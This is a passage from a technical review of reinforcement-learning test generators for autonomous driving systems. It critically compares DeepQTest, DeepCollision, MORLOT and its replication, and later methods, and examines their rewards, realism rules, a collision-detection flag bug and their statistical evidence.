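Here TTC is the shortest time-to-collision with any moving road user during the three seconds after the action. The function $n(x) = (x - \min)/(\max - \min)$ rescales a value to lie between 0 and 1. If the minimum is zero, the maximum cancels out and the reward is $\ln(7/\text{TTC})$. The generator then receives 0.69 for a time-to-collision of 3.5 seconds and 2.30 for 0.7 seconds, but loses 1 point for 8 seconds.

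The distance reward has the same form, with a threshold of 10 metres. An obstacle earns 0.69 at 5 metres and 2.30 at 1 metre. The reward doesn't depend on direction, so a car that appears 8 metres away in the next lane earns 0.22 immediately, even if it never comes near Apollo's path.

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Lu and colleagues found that it stays below 5 m/s³ in normal driving, so their third reward is

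$$r = \begin{cases} e^{\,n(\text{jerk})/n(5)} - 1 & \text{if jerk is at least } 5 \text{ m/s}^3 \\ -1 & \text{if it is lower} \end{cases}$$

If the minimum is again zero, a jerk of 5 earns a reward of 1.72 and a jerk of 10 earns 6.39. A sudden stop behind a braking bus could earn a large reward without any danger of a collision.

None of the three rewards includes a bonus for a collision, and a collision ends the drive. Ignoring the discount, three steps with a time-to-collision of 0.7 seconds earn 6.9 points, while a single step at 0.07 seconds followed by a crash earns 4.6. The rewards therefore don't always favour crashing over a long run of near misses. Such a run would be hard to keep up, though, and the penalty of 1 for every calm step discourages long drives. Because no generator was rewarded directly for collisions, the number of collisions is an independent measure of success.

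### The experiment

DeepQTest tested Apollo on the same four San Francisco roads as DeepCollision, R1 to R4. (AVASTRA's four roads are different.) R3 and R4 both begin with a T-junction, where Apollo turns left from one four-lane road into another.

DeepQTest trained twelve models, one for each combination of three rewards and four weather settings, and tested each in the kind of weather it was trained in. Training used segments of one to two kilometres from the same San Francisco map, so the results don't show how well DeepQTest would work in a new city. Each model then made 20 drives on each road, still picking a random action 5% of the time.

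The random baseline picks from the same 142 actions. The greedy baseline saves the simulation state and tries every action for three seconds, returning to the saved state after each one. It then carries out the action with the highest immediate reward. Each decision therefore takes about seven minutes of simulated driving. Together, DeepQTest and these two baselines made 2,880 drives.

DeepQTest beat both baselines with all three rewards, and all the overall differences were statistically significant. The table gives the effect sizes for collisions, where a higher value favours DeepQTest, and for time to first collision, where a lower value does:

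| Reward | Â12 for collisions, against the two baselines | Â12 for time to first collision |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 0.78 and 0.83 | 0.15 and 0.18 |
| Distance | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| Jerk | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.27 and 0.28 |

The advantage also held on individual roads. Of the 32 separate comparisons of collisions (four roads, four kinds of weather, two baselines), 31 were significant with the time-to-collision reward, 31 with the distance reward, and 24 with the jerk reward.

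The two columns of effect sizes are not independent evidence, because a generator that causes more collisions almost automatically gets a better time. On R4 on the clear day, for example, the random generator caused no collisions and DeepQTest caused 17, and the printed effect size for time is exactly what results from counting a drive without a collision as slower than any drive with one. This is still better than leaving out the drives without a collision, as the AVASTRA study did.

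#### From effect sizes to collisions

A drive in this experiment contains either one collision or none, so the effect sizes can be converted into collision rates. If generator A crashes Apollo in a share $p_A$ of its drives and generator B in a share $p_B$, then

$$\hat{A}_{12} = 0.5 + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

Lu and colleagues give the number of collisions for the time-to-collision reward, and this formula supplies the others. Each entry for a kind of weather is out of 80 drives:

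| Weather | Time-to-collision reward | Distance reward | Jerk reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 62 | 58 | 52 |
| Rainy night | 61 | 65 | 45 |
| Clear day | 67 | 63 | 50 |
| Clear night | 66 | 63 | 50 |
| All 320 drives | 256 (80%) | 249 (78%) | 197 (62%) |

In the comparison with the time-to-collision reward, one baseline caused a collision in 13% of drives and the other in 23%. The paper's summary and its road-by-road results disagree about which baseline was "random" and which was "greedy", so it is unclear which rate belongs to which. In the comparisons with the other two rewards, both baselines caused a collision in between 17% and 20% of drives.

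So the greedy generator was at best slightly better than the random one, which is odd because it tries out every action before choosing. One explanation is that a crash takes several actions to set up. DeepQTest's collisions came after about 10.6 seconds on average, or three to four actions, and an action that sets up a later crash may earn no reward at first. Alternatively, the baseline may have a technical fault. Returning LGSVL to a saved state does not necessarily restore Apollo's record of the objects it is tracking and the path it has planned, so an action that caused a crash in the trial might not cause one when the generator repeats it. In that case, beating the greedy generator would be weak evidence that planning ahead helps.

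The result against the random generator is more solid, even when training time is included. Each model trained on 40,000 observed states, which at three seconds each is about 33 hours of simulated driving. If a random drive lasts two minutes, a random generator could complete 1,000 drives in that time and cause between 130 and 230 collisions. A trained DeepQTest model causes a collision in four out of five drives, and its drives last about 20 seconds, so it would catch up within about two hours. This estimate ignores the time needed to restart the simulator, which would slow DeepQTest more because its drives are shorter. DeepQTest would still make up for its training time much sooner than AVASTRA, at least for a tester who wants hundreds of crashes on roads like these.

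### Which reward was best

Each of the two proximity rewards, time-to-collision and distance, led to the lowest values of its own measure. This shows that the learning worked, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The two did not differ significantly in collisions in any weather. Both caused significantly more collisions than the jerk reward on the rainy night, the clear day and the clear night, but not on the rainy day.

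Lu and colleagues recommend the time-to-collision reward. Its advantage over the distance reward is in jerk, on which it scored higher in all four kinds of weather. On this evidence, a tester who only wants collisions could use either reward equally well.

Surprisingly, the time-to-collision reward also produced more jerk than the jerk reward did, and the difference was significant in every weather except the clear night. Lu and colleagues compared two drives to find out why. With the jerk-trained generator, jerk was 2.44, 3.82, 6.12 and 10.42 over four steps. With the generator trained on time to collision, it was 4.64, 8.58 and 8.02 over three. The jerk-trained generator reached a higher peak but took longer to get there, while the other caused a collision quickly, with high jerk along the way.

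The study measures jerk as the average over all the steps in a drive, which is 5.7 for the first of these drives and 7.1 for the second. The learner, however, maximises the total of a reward that grows exponentially. By the printed formula, with a minimum of zero and no discount, the two drives' totals are almost the same, at 7.4 and 7.5 points. A generator can therefore achieve a high total reward and still have a lower average jerk, because the calm steps at the start of a longer drive bring the average down.

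The three measures are only moderately related. A short time-to-collision tends to go with a short distance and a rough ride. Over all drives, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation, was 0.42 between time-to-collision and distance, −0.25 between jerk and time-to-collision, and −0.29 between jerk and distance.

### What the four kinds of weather show

The rewards ranked in nearly the same order in every kind of weather, so a tester can probably choose one without considering the weather. This ranking is little evidence of how weather affects Apollo.

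Each model was tested only in the weather it was trained in. If the rainy-day model causes 62 collisions and the clear-day model 67, the difference could come from Apollo's reaction to rain, from different strategies the two models learned, or from luck in training, since each combination had only one training run. A model could also hide the weather's effect by adapting to it. If Apollo detected pedestrians less well in the rain, the rain-trained model could rely on pedestrians while the clear-weather model learned to use braking cars, and both might reach a collision rate of 80%. To isolate the effect of weather, Lu and colleagues could have run one trained model in all four settings or replayed the same list of actions in each.

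The baselines offer a cleaner test, because they involve no training. The effect sizes imply these totals for the random and greedy generators together:

| Weather | Collisions in 480 baseline drives |
|---|---|
| Rainy day | 96 |
| Rainy night | 86 |
| Clear day | 90 |
| Clear night | 84 |

Apollo crashed in 19.0% of drives in heavy rain and 18.1% under a clear sky. With 960 drives in each group, a difference of five percentage points would probably have been visible. Heavy rain and the hour of the day seem to have had very little effect on how often Apollo crashed, which fits the finding that AVASTRA performed almost as well without its weather actions.

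The simulated tests don't show whether Apollo copes well with real rain. LGSVL's rain may look heavy but barely disturb the simulated camera and lidar. Real roads also flood, and real sensors get dirty.

### Re-scoring DeepCollision

Lu and colleagues compared the time-to-collision version of DeepQTest with the recommended model from the DeepCollision study. They divided each drive into overlapping three-second scenarios and used a set of rules to classify each one as realistic or unrealistic.

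DeepQTest follows some of the rules when it places objects, and others limit how much the weather can change. Within an hour, rain may change by at most 20 percentage points, cloud by 25, fog by 10 and road wetness by 5. The time of day may not advance faster than the simulation's clock.

| Road | DeepQTest: realistic collisions in 20 drives, by weather | DeepCollision: realistic collisions in 20 drives | DeepCollision: unrealistic collisions | DeepCollision: share of all scenarios judged unrealistic |
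|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 16 to 17 | 19 | 23 | 59% |
| R2 | 15 to 17 | 13 | 9 | 11% |
| R3 | 13 to 18 | 2 | 94 | 97% |
| R4 | 15 to 17 | 2 | 145 | 97% |

On R1 and R2, the difference in realistic collisions was not significant in any weather. DeepQTest's lead comes entirely from R3 and R4, where almost all of DeepCollision's crashes failed the realism rules.

Lu and colleagues replayed the unrealistic scenarios and found four causes:

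- **A jump in time.** The clock went from noon to 8 p.m. in one step, and Apollo hit a pedestrian.
- **A jump in weather.** A sunny street turned foggy at once while Apollo and another vehicle were both moving into the left lane, and they collided.
- **An object too close.** A truck appeared beside the car and left it no time to react.
- **Overlapping objects.** A truck appeared in the space that the car already occupied.

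The last two are useless for testing, since no driving system could avoid a truck that appears on top of it. They also explain much of what happened on R3 and R4, where DeepCollision often added obstacles while Apollo was turning left or entering the new lane.

#### How fair was the comparison?

DeepQTest's design guaranteed its perfect score for realism. Its program enforces the placement rules, and its learner cannot control the weather or the time of day, so even random actions could not have broken the rules. DeepCollision's designers deliberately gave their learner control of both, and wrote the realism rules only afterwards.

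The weather rules also make conditions change more slowly than they can in reality. At 5 percentage points an hour, a dry road would take 20 hours to become fully wet, while a real cloudburst can soak it in minutes. As printed, the formulas would never exclude anything because they swap "maximum" and "minimum", though the program presumably uses them correctly.

The rules also compare the current weather with the weather an hour earlier, which could account for much of the 97%, because DeepCollision's drives lasted about two minutes at most. If its learner brings on fog in the first few seconds, every later scenario in that drive breaks the rule, even if the fog doesn't change. A crash a minute later counts as unrealistic, although Apollo has had plenty of time to adapt, such a crash could easily happen on a foggy day, and engineers could learn something from it.

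DeepQTest ends a drive at the first collision, so it can cause at most 20 collisions in 20 drives. DeepCollision keeps driving after a collision, and it produced between four and nine times as many scenarios per road. The longer drives gave DeepCollision more chances to cause a realistic collision, which makes its poor result on R3 and R4 look worse.

But they also distort the percentages. On R1, 0.55% of DeepCollision's scenarios were realistic collisions, compared with at least 2.02% of DeepQTest's, and Lu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of DeepQTest. Suppose two generators each cause a crash after 10 seconds, but the first drive ends there and the second continues for another 80 seconds without incident. Both generators found the same crash, but the second has a much lower percentage of collision scenarios. The number of collisions per drive is the better measure, and on R1 DeepCollision's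 is slightly higher.

The ranking on R3 and R4 would also be different without the realism rules. On those roads, every DeepCollision drive contained at least one unrealistic collision, while DeepQTest caused a collision in 13 to 18 of 20 drives. The comparison supports the claim that DeepQTest produces far fewer crashes that engineers have to throw away, but it does not show that its learning or its camera and lidar input is better. Testing that would require a version of DeepCollision with the same placement rule and fixed weather. Such a version might do well, since AVASTRA caused twice as many collisions with its placement rule as without it.

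DeepQTest also found its realistic collisions sooner, after an average of 7 to 16 seconds depending on road and weather, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for DeepCollision. DeepCollision's averages of 21 and 30 seconds on R3 and R4 come from only two collisions each, so they aren't very reliable.

### Two measures of diversity

Lu and colleagues also measured how varied each drive was. The learner sends commands to the simulator through a programming interface (API), and a drive's API diversity is the number of different commands divided by the total number. A drive with five commands, two of them identical, scores 4/5, or 0.8.

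Scenario diversity measures how much the events on the road differ between scenarios. The program describes each moment by 11 properties, including Apollo's manoeuvre and speed, the weather, the traffic light, and the type, movement and distance of the road users nearby. It records six moments for each three-second scenario and calculates the similarity of each pair of scenarios on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's diversity is 1 minus its similarity, and the drive's score combines the diversity of all the pairs.

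The jerk reward led in both API diversity and scenario diversity. When its drives were paired with drives from the time-to-collision reward, they had higher API diversity in 58% to 68% of pairs, depending on the weather, and higher scenario diversity in 61% to 66%. All the differences were significant except the one in API diversity on the rainy day.

The likely reason is that the jerk reward gave the learner less direction. Many different events can make a car brake or swerve sharply, so the learner had less reason to repeat a few commands. Lu and colleagues suspect that this reward is less effective at training a stable model. It also caused fewer collisions, so more of its drives continued into new situations. High diversity is not obviously a success here, because a generator that picked uniformly at random from 142 commands would score about 0.94 for API diversity over 20 steps without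 having learned anything. The study does not give diversity scores for the random baseline, which would have shown whether the jerk-trained generator had learned to vary its commands or was just choosing them with little direction.

DeepQTest scored significantly higher than DeepCollision on API diversity on all four roads. The measure favours DeepQTest, because DeepCollision has longer drives and a shorter list of commands, so its commands repeat more often. With random picks, the expected score is 0.99 for four picks from DeepQTest's 142 commands and 0.77 for thirty picks from DeepCollision's 52.

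Scenario diversity is more informative because it depends on what happened, not on the list of commands. DeepQTest was ahead on R1 and R2 in all four kinds of weather and on R3 in three of them, but on R4 only on the rainy night. DeepCollision may score lower even on this measure because it continues the drive after a crash. If Apollo stays stuck against an obstacle, the drive fills with nearly identical scenarios.

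Both measures cover variety within a single drive, and a DeepQTest drive contains at most one crash. They can't show whether 20 drives led to 20 different crashes or to the same crash 20 times, which matters more to an engineer. *Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, 2023), a short conference paper, partly answers this. It describes RLTester, a generator that also has 142 actions and a reward based on time-to-collision. RLTester caused 256 collisions, of which 192 were unique. DeepQTest's time-to-collision models also caused 256 in total, so the two papers probably report on the same drives. If so, about three quarters of those DeepQTest crashes were distinct by that count.

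### A revised version

Lu and colleagues submitted the study to *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2023. They have since revised it, retitled it and submitted it to the *Journal of Systems and Software*. Lu still lists it as submitted in *Research*, an online publication list from 2026. The new abstract appears in the project's code repository, Simula-COMPLEX's *Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning-based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. It presents the combination of camera and lidar data as the main contribution, no longer mentions the recorded weather, and refers to four baselines instead of the three in the 2023 version.

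## MORLOT and the replication that did not confirm it

DeepCollision, AVASTRA and DeepQTest all search for collisions. Testers usually have other requirements to check as well, such as whether the vehicle keeps to its lane and stops at red lights. Dividing the test time equally among the requirements is wasteful, because the driving system may never break some of them, and the time set aside for those is lost. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, proposed a generator called MORLOT that works on all the requirements together and decides during the drive which one to pursue. ("DNN" stands for deep neural network.)

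MORLOT adapts many-objective search, a family of methods that pursue many goals, typically more than four, in a single search. Two such methods, MOSA and FITEST, are genetic algorithms that archive the best test for each goal and focus on goals that no test has met yet. MORLOT keeps the archive and the list of unmet goals but replaces evolution with Q-learning, so it can react during the drive.

### One table for each requirement

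Ul Haq and colleagues set six requirements. The vehicle under test must stay in its lane, must not hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or a static object such as a traffic sign, must reach its destination in time, and must obey traffic lights. MORLOT is designed to make the vehicle break as many of the six as possible.

MORLOT keeps a separate Q-table for each of the six requirements and updates every table with its own reward after each step. The best action often differs between tables, and MORLOT can take only one, so it uses the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, on the assumption that this requirement is the closest to being broken. In an example from Giamattei and colleagues, a car is 10 metres away and a pedestrian is 20 metres away, so MORLOT uses the table for hitting the car. Once it has caused that collision, it drops that requirement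 and targets the others.

For most requirements the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1/d & \text{if } d > 0 \\ 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if the vehicle breaks the requirement} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in question, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the lane and the destination, a greater distance is worse, so the program uses $1-d$ in place of $d$. The traffic-light requirement earns nothing until the vehicle runs a red light.

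The state consists of 19 numbers, which describe the positions and movements of the vehicle under test, one vehicle in front of it and one pedestrian, plus the rain, the fog and the height of the sun. Of the 17 actions, 16 make a small change and one does nothing. Four actions raise or lower the front vehicle's throttle by 0.1, or move its steering left or right by 0.01, on a scale where 1 is full lock. Six change the weather and light, and six change the pedestrian's speed or direction. Ul Haq and colleagues kept the changes small so that the traffic would move in physically possible ways. They also limited how the other road users could behave, to rule out trivial failures such as a pedestrian running into the vehicle under test.

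### The original result

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser in CARLA on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, all from a town absent from TransFuser's training data. They compared MORLOT with random search, MOSA and FITEST, and ran each method ten times on each road for four hours. MORLOT began with entirely random actions and lowered their share to 10% over the first 48 minutes.

They counted how many of the six requirements each run broke at least once. Their counts for the individual requirements give these averages per run:

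| Road | MORLOT | Random search | MOSA | FITEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Left turn | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Right turn | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

MORLOT's lead over each competing method was statistically significant on every road, with Â12 between 0.88 and 1.00. Neither MOSA nor FITEST beat random search on any road, and MOSA did significantly worse than random search on the right turn.

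Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the poor results of MOSA and FITEST to the enormous number of possible scenarios. The short test time must also have mattered. A drive took about five minutes on average, so four hours allowed about 48 drives, or eight generations with a population of six. That is too few for a genetic search to make much progress when each scenario is a list of up to 2,500 actions.

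MORLOT's lead over random search came mostly from collisions with another vehicle and red-light violations. Across the three roads, MORLOT found a requirement violation in 84 cases and random search in 42, and these two kinds made up 30 of the 42 extra cases. MOSA, FITEST and random search found neither kind in any of their 90 runs, while MORLOT found a collision with the vehicle in front in all ten runs on the straight road and all ten on the left turn.

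The original paper's explanation was that only MORLOT could control the vehicle in front well enough. In one of its scenarios, that vehicle stopped abruptly and slowly left the camera's view, and TransFuser drove into it. But a result of exactly zero for three methods on three roads could also mean that the program wasn't recording these collisions.

### The collision-detection flag

Giamattei and colleagues reran the published code for MORLOT and random search and found that the program did miss collisions. The code has a true-or-false setting named "RL" that determines how the program detects that the vehicle has broken a requirement. The instructions did not originally mention this setting.

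CARLA's simulated sensors write every collision and lane departure to a file. The flag should be set to true for a reinforcement-learning generator, which reads this file after every step and then deletes it. Random search was written to read the file only at the end of a drive, and needs the flag set to false. If a tester runs random search with the flag set to true, which was the default, the program does not use the sensor records and counts a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reaches zero.

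That distance is a poor test for a collision because the program calculates it from the centres of the boxes around the objects, whereas the sensors register a collision as soon as the boxes touch. Depending on the angle, two cars can crash while the calculated distance stays above zero. In the logged collisions, the distance usually came close to the threshold but did not cross it. MORLOT did not have this problem, because its version of the program set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation.

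Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran random search both ways, "corrected" with the flag set to false and "uncorrected" with the default. They used the same three roads and the same four-hour limit, but 20 runs instead of ten. Before the tests, they checked that TransFuser completed all three routes without a violation when nothing disturbed it. The table gives the average number of violations per run, counting all six requirements:

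| Road | MORLOT | Corrected random search | Uncorrected random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT easily beat uncorrected random search, as it had in the original study, but it did not beat corrected random search. MORLOT and corrected random search did not differ significantly on any road in how many different requirements they broke (p = 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00) or in how quickly they broke them.

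Twenty runs could be too few to detect a small advantage, but the averages are so close that any advantage would hardly matter. MORLOT caused 6.5% more violations on the left turn, 2.8% more on the right turn and slightly fewer on the straight road.

The results for individual requirements confirm that the flag was responsible. Corrected random search recorded an average of 1.50 collisions with the vehicle in front per run on the straight road, 9.20 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn. The uncorrected version recorded none. It also recorded no red-light violations on the right turn, where the corrected version averaged 1.20. Both versions averaged 4.90 lane departures on the left turn, so the program could detect these without the sensors.

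The totals overstate the number of separate incidents, because when the vehicle hit the one in front, it had usually also left its lane. One sentence in the replication paper also mistakenly states that setting the flag to true improves the measured result of random search. The description of the method and all the results indicate that false is the correct setting.

Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun MOSA or FITEST, so they neither confirmed nor refuted MORLOT's lead over many-objective search. The same fault probably affected both methods, since, like random search, they do not use reinforcement learning and recorded the same zeros. If so, the original figures are weak evidence of how well MOSA and FITEST work.

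Giamattei and colleagues report that the developers of MORLOT later added the flag to the instructions for their code. The developers do not appear to have published a formal reply.

### Why the tables learned almost nothing

MORLOT did about as well as random search because it was, in effect, choosing at random. A Q-table is useful only if states recur. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joins the exact values of all 19 variables into a string that labels a row of the table, so any tiny difference creates a new row. They recorded the table's size in three extra runs on each road and found that it grew almost in line with the number of steps, so almost every step led to a state that was not yet in the table.

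In a new state, the generator has no information for ranking the 17 actions. Later in the study, Giamattei and colleagues recorded the choices of a Q-learning generator with only one goal, and it picked all the actions about equally often, as random search does.

The original paper describes a coarser state, with the road divided into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, speeds and accelerations rounded to one decimal place, and weather changed in steps of 2.5. The code did not do this, or did not do it for every variable. Even the coarser state would probably have been too fine, because the positions of the two vehicles and the settings for rain, fog and light alone allow about a billion combinations, while 48 drives of at most 2,500 steps contain at most 120,000 states. Some states near the start of a drive would have recurred, because every drive begins the same way, but few later ones would.

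Ul Haq and colleagues had argued that a poor choice of grid could not affect their conclusion because it could only put MORLOT at a disadvantage. That argument was reasonable as long as MORLOT outperformed the methods it was compared with, but it offered no way to detect that the tables were contributing almost nothing.

#### Rewards that led nowhere

The second problem is in the rewards. Giamattei and colleagues give the average reward for five of the six requirements:

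| Requirement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Do not hit the vehicle in front | 12.1 |
| Do not hit the pedestrian | 9.0 |
| Do not hit static objects | 6.8 |
| Stay in the lane | 1.7 |
| Reach the destination | 0.8 |

Ul Haq and colleagues had scaled the distances so that every requirement would count equally, but the averages differ by a factor of 15. MORLOT's rule treats a high reward as a sign that the vehicle is about to break a requirement. This is wrong for static objects, because the vehicle regularly passes signs and posts at a moderate distance, which earns a steady reward without a collision. No method caused a collision with a static object in any of the 300 runs in the two studies.

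Once MORLOT has caused collisions with the vehicle in front and the pedestrian, static objects have the highest remaining reward. The rule then follows the static-object table for the rest of the four hours, ignoring the other goals. MORLOT was supposed to prevent this waste of time on a requirement that the vehicle under test never breaks.

Two other rewards give the generator almost no guidance. The destination reward is highest at the start of the route and falls as the vehicle advances, almost regardless of what the generator does. The traffic-light reward is zero until the vehicle runs a red light, which happens very rarely on two of the three roads.

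These rewards are probably not the main reason for MORLOT's result. If nearly every state is new, all six tables give arbitrary actions, so it doesn't matter which table the rule uses. Better rewards would help only once the generator could recognise similar states.

### A deep Q-network with one goal

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to fix both problems. They gave the generator a single goal, to make the vehicle under test hit the vehicle in front, and replaced the table with a DQN. They kept the 19 variables, the 17 actions and the reward. A drive now ended when the vehicle under test collided with or overtook the vehicle in front.

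They compared the DQN with single-goal Q-learning and corrected random search, again in 20 four-hour runs on each road. Because the four hours included training, this comparison is fairer than those in the AVASTRA and DeepQTest studies.

Reducing the goals from six to one did not help Q-learning, which did no better than random search on any road. This supports the view that the Q-table was the main problem.

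The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, and fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.004). But in four hours, random search averaged only about one collision on the straight road and less than one on the right turn, compared with 11 on the left turn. Doubling the rate on the first two roads therefore produced roughly one extra collision in four hours.

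The DQN was also faster on the straight road, where its first collision came about an hour earlier on average. For the first 50 minutes, while it was still exploring, it found collisions at the same rate as random search. Giamattei and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of collisions over time, which is larger when collisions are found earlier. The DQN's lead on this measure was significant on the right turn but not on the straight road. Their text and table give different values for these areas, though both put the DQN ahead on the same two roads.

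#### How closeness misled it on the left turn

On the left turn, the DQN kept reducing the distance between the two vehicles as training went on. The number of collisions did not rise, because of the paths the vehicle in front took.

On all three roads, TransFuser collided with a vehicle in front that had stopped and was blocking only part of the lane. In most collisions, that vehicle had run into an obstacle beside the road and stopped with its tail still in the lane. In the others, it had simply stopped partly in the lane.

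On the left turn, an obstacle stands at the beginning of the bend, directly ahead of the starting point, so the vehicle in front only has to drive straight to hit it. Random search is well suited to this because only two of the 17 actions affect the steering, and they cancel each other out. After 500 random steps, the steering is typically about 0.08 away from straight ahead.

The DQN instead learned to steer the vehicle in front so that it fell back towards the vehicle under test. This earned a higher reward at every step, but it took the vehicle away from the obstacle that would have caused the crash. On the other two roads, the obstacles stood on the right, so steering to reduce the distance also took the vehicle into them.

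A bonus of 1,000,000 looks large enough to outweigh any reward for closeness, but the discount factor was 0.9 and the generator acted at every simulation step. A collision 100 steps ahead is therefore worth only

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 27$$

Staying at a distance that earns 12.1 points per step, the average in the MORLOT runs, is worth

$$\frac{12.1}{1 - 0.9} = 121$$

From that far away, the generator gains more by moving a little closer than by setting up a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same collision would be worth about 366,000. Giamattei and colleagues did not test other discount factors, so it is unclear how much a factor of 0.99 would have helped.

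Rewarding closeness worked well in DeepQTest, but DeepQTest could place a new pedestrian or vehicle in the car's path. The generator here could only nudge a vehicle already driving ahead.

The right-turn road begins with a long straight stretch, and every collision on it happened before the turn. The DQN's two successes therefore came from nearly the same situation, and its one failure came on the only road where the bend played a part. Three roads are too few to show which kinds of road suit a DQN.

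The number of collisions is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Random search and the DQN both exposed TransFuser's trouble with a partly blocked lane, so a tester who wanted only to discover that weakness could have used either. The weakness seems real, because a careful driver with enough room would stop for a stationary car or steer around it, though neither study checked how much room TransFuser had.

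### The lane and the pedestrian

Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other goals, making the vehicle leave its lane and making it hit the pedestrian. This took another 960 hours of computing. Together with the first goal, it gives nine comparisons between the DQN and random search:

| Goal | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle in front | DQN better | Random search better | DQN better |
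| Leave the lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Hit the pedestrian | Random search better | No significant difference | Random search better |

The DQN won two of the nine comparisons and lost three, so the claim in the replication's abstract that the new generator "outperforms random search" is too favourable.

However, the DQN tended to do better where random search rarely succeeded. On the straight road, it made the vehicle leave its lane in three of 20 runs, compared with one for random search. On the right turn, it did so in two runs and random search in none. These differences are far too small to be significant, but they favor the DQN, as do its two clear wins. For the pedestrian on the left turn, where random search also had few successes, the DQN was ahead with a p-value of 0.0505, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Giamattei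 and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would take about 140 runs.

Random search won all three of its comparisons where failures were common. This may be partly because a drive that often crashes after small random changes was already close to a crash, and a learned habit can easily steer it away from one, as happened on the left turn.

If the pattern is real, a tester should start with random search and then use a learned generator for the requirements that random search has not broken. Learning would also become more useful as driving systems improve, as Giamattei and colleagues suggest. However, they noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and all the evidence for it comes from one driving system on three short routes.

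They recommend that future generators describe the state by where the vehicles are relative to each other, so that the same situation looks the same anywhere on the road. Each action should be a whole manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the generator should wait for it to take effect before choosing the next. When each action changes the steering by only 0.01, it takes 100 actions to go from straight ahead to full lock, which makes it hard to learn which of them led to a crash. They also suggest replacing inverse distance with DeepCollision's collision probability.

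### Later work

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, also address testing against several requirements. Their scenario generator controls two vehicles around a car driven by Interfuser, another driving system from the CARLA leaderboard. Each of its 12 actions is a manoeuvre by one of the two vehicles, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and lasts 40 simulator steps. The state includes each vehicle's distance, speed and heading relative to the car under test.

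Wu and colleagues object that MORLOT treats its requirements as independent. It can succeed by breaking each requirement in a separate drive, whereas they want a single drive to break two at once. They tested ten pairs of goals on six roads with two methods. One was a DQN that received the average of the two rewards. The other, envelope Q-learning, estimates the two rewards separately and trains one network to work with any weighting of them. MORLOT instead has a separate learner for each goal and switches between them.

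Both methods clearly beat random search in a pilot study. In the main experiment, the DQN with the averaged reward caused a collision in about 44% of drives and envelope Q-learning in about 45%, a difference that was not significant. Envelope Q-learning caused violations of both requirements in 32% of drives, compared with 27% for the DQN, and produced more varied scenarios. The violations caused by the DQN were somewhat more severe.

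Keeping the goals separate therefore seems to help little if a tester mainly wants collisions. The two methods tied overall, but their results differed widely for some pairs of goals. When the goals were to slow the vehicle's progress along its route and to make its speed differ from that of the traffic, the odds of a collision were 12 times higher with envelope Q-learning than with the DQN. The DQN did better with some other pairs. Wu and colleagues appear to have trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

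In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) compared random and learned generators on seven kinds of road, and their results partly support the pattern in the replication. They surrounded a car controlled by the IDM with several other vehicles in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and counted crashes involving several vehicles and dangerous reactions such as driving off the road. On a straight road, 5.2% of drives ended in such a failure when each surrounding vehicle followed its own learned policy, compared with 0.1% when the vehicles acted at random. Where two roads merged, the learned policies only about doubled the failure rate, from 5.4% with random actions to 11.0%.

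The learned policies' proportional lead was largest where random search found almost nothing, as one would expect from the replication. But they led on all seven kinds of road, including the easy ones. They had also trained beforehand in a separate, simplified environment, and Liang and Zheng did not count that training time.

Others have continued to recommend MORLOT since the replication. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a car maker and asked which methods they could use. The paper summarises MORLOT as a way "to efficiently find failures" and does not cite the replication. The practitioners, however, found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret, thought that a search aimed only at breaking requirements might produce unrealistic ones, and asked for further constraints to keep them plausible.

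## Dense reinforcement learning: estimating how often crashes happen

Random search caused about 15 violations in four hours on MORLOT's left turn, but that count can't tell us how often TransFuser would fail in ordinary traffic, where the car in front seldom runs into an obstacle and stops with its tail in the lane. A regulator deciding whether to allow a vehicle on public roads needs to know that rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate it in their *Nature* paper, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. Their test generator makes simulated traffic more dangerous than real traffic by a known amount, so they can correct the crash count afterwards. Adaptive stress testing also uses a model of how likely each event is, but it looks for the single most likely crash.

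The direct way to estimate how often a vehicle crashes is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Estimating a crash rate to within 30% with 95% confidence takes about 43 crashes. A vehicle as safe as those drivers would need about 14 million simulated miles to have that many, and the test would have to be repeated for every new version of its software.

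### Weighting the crashes

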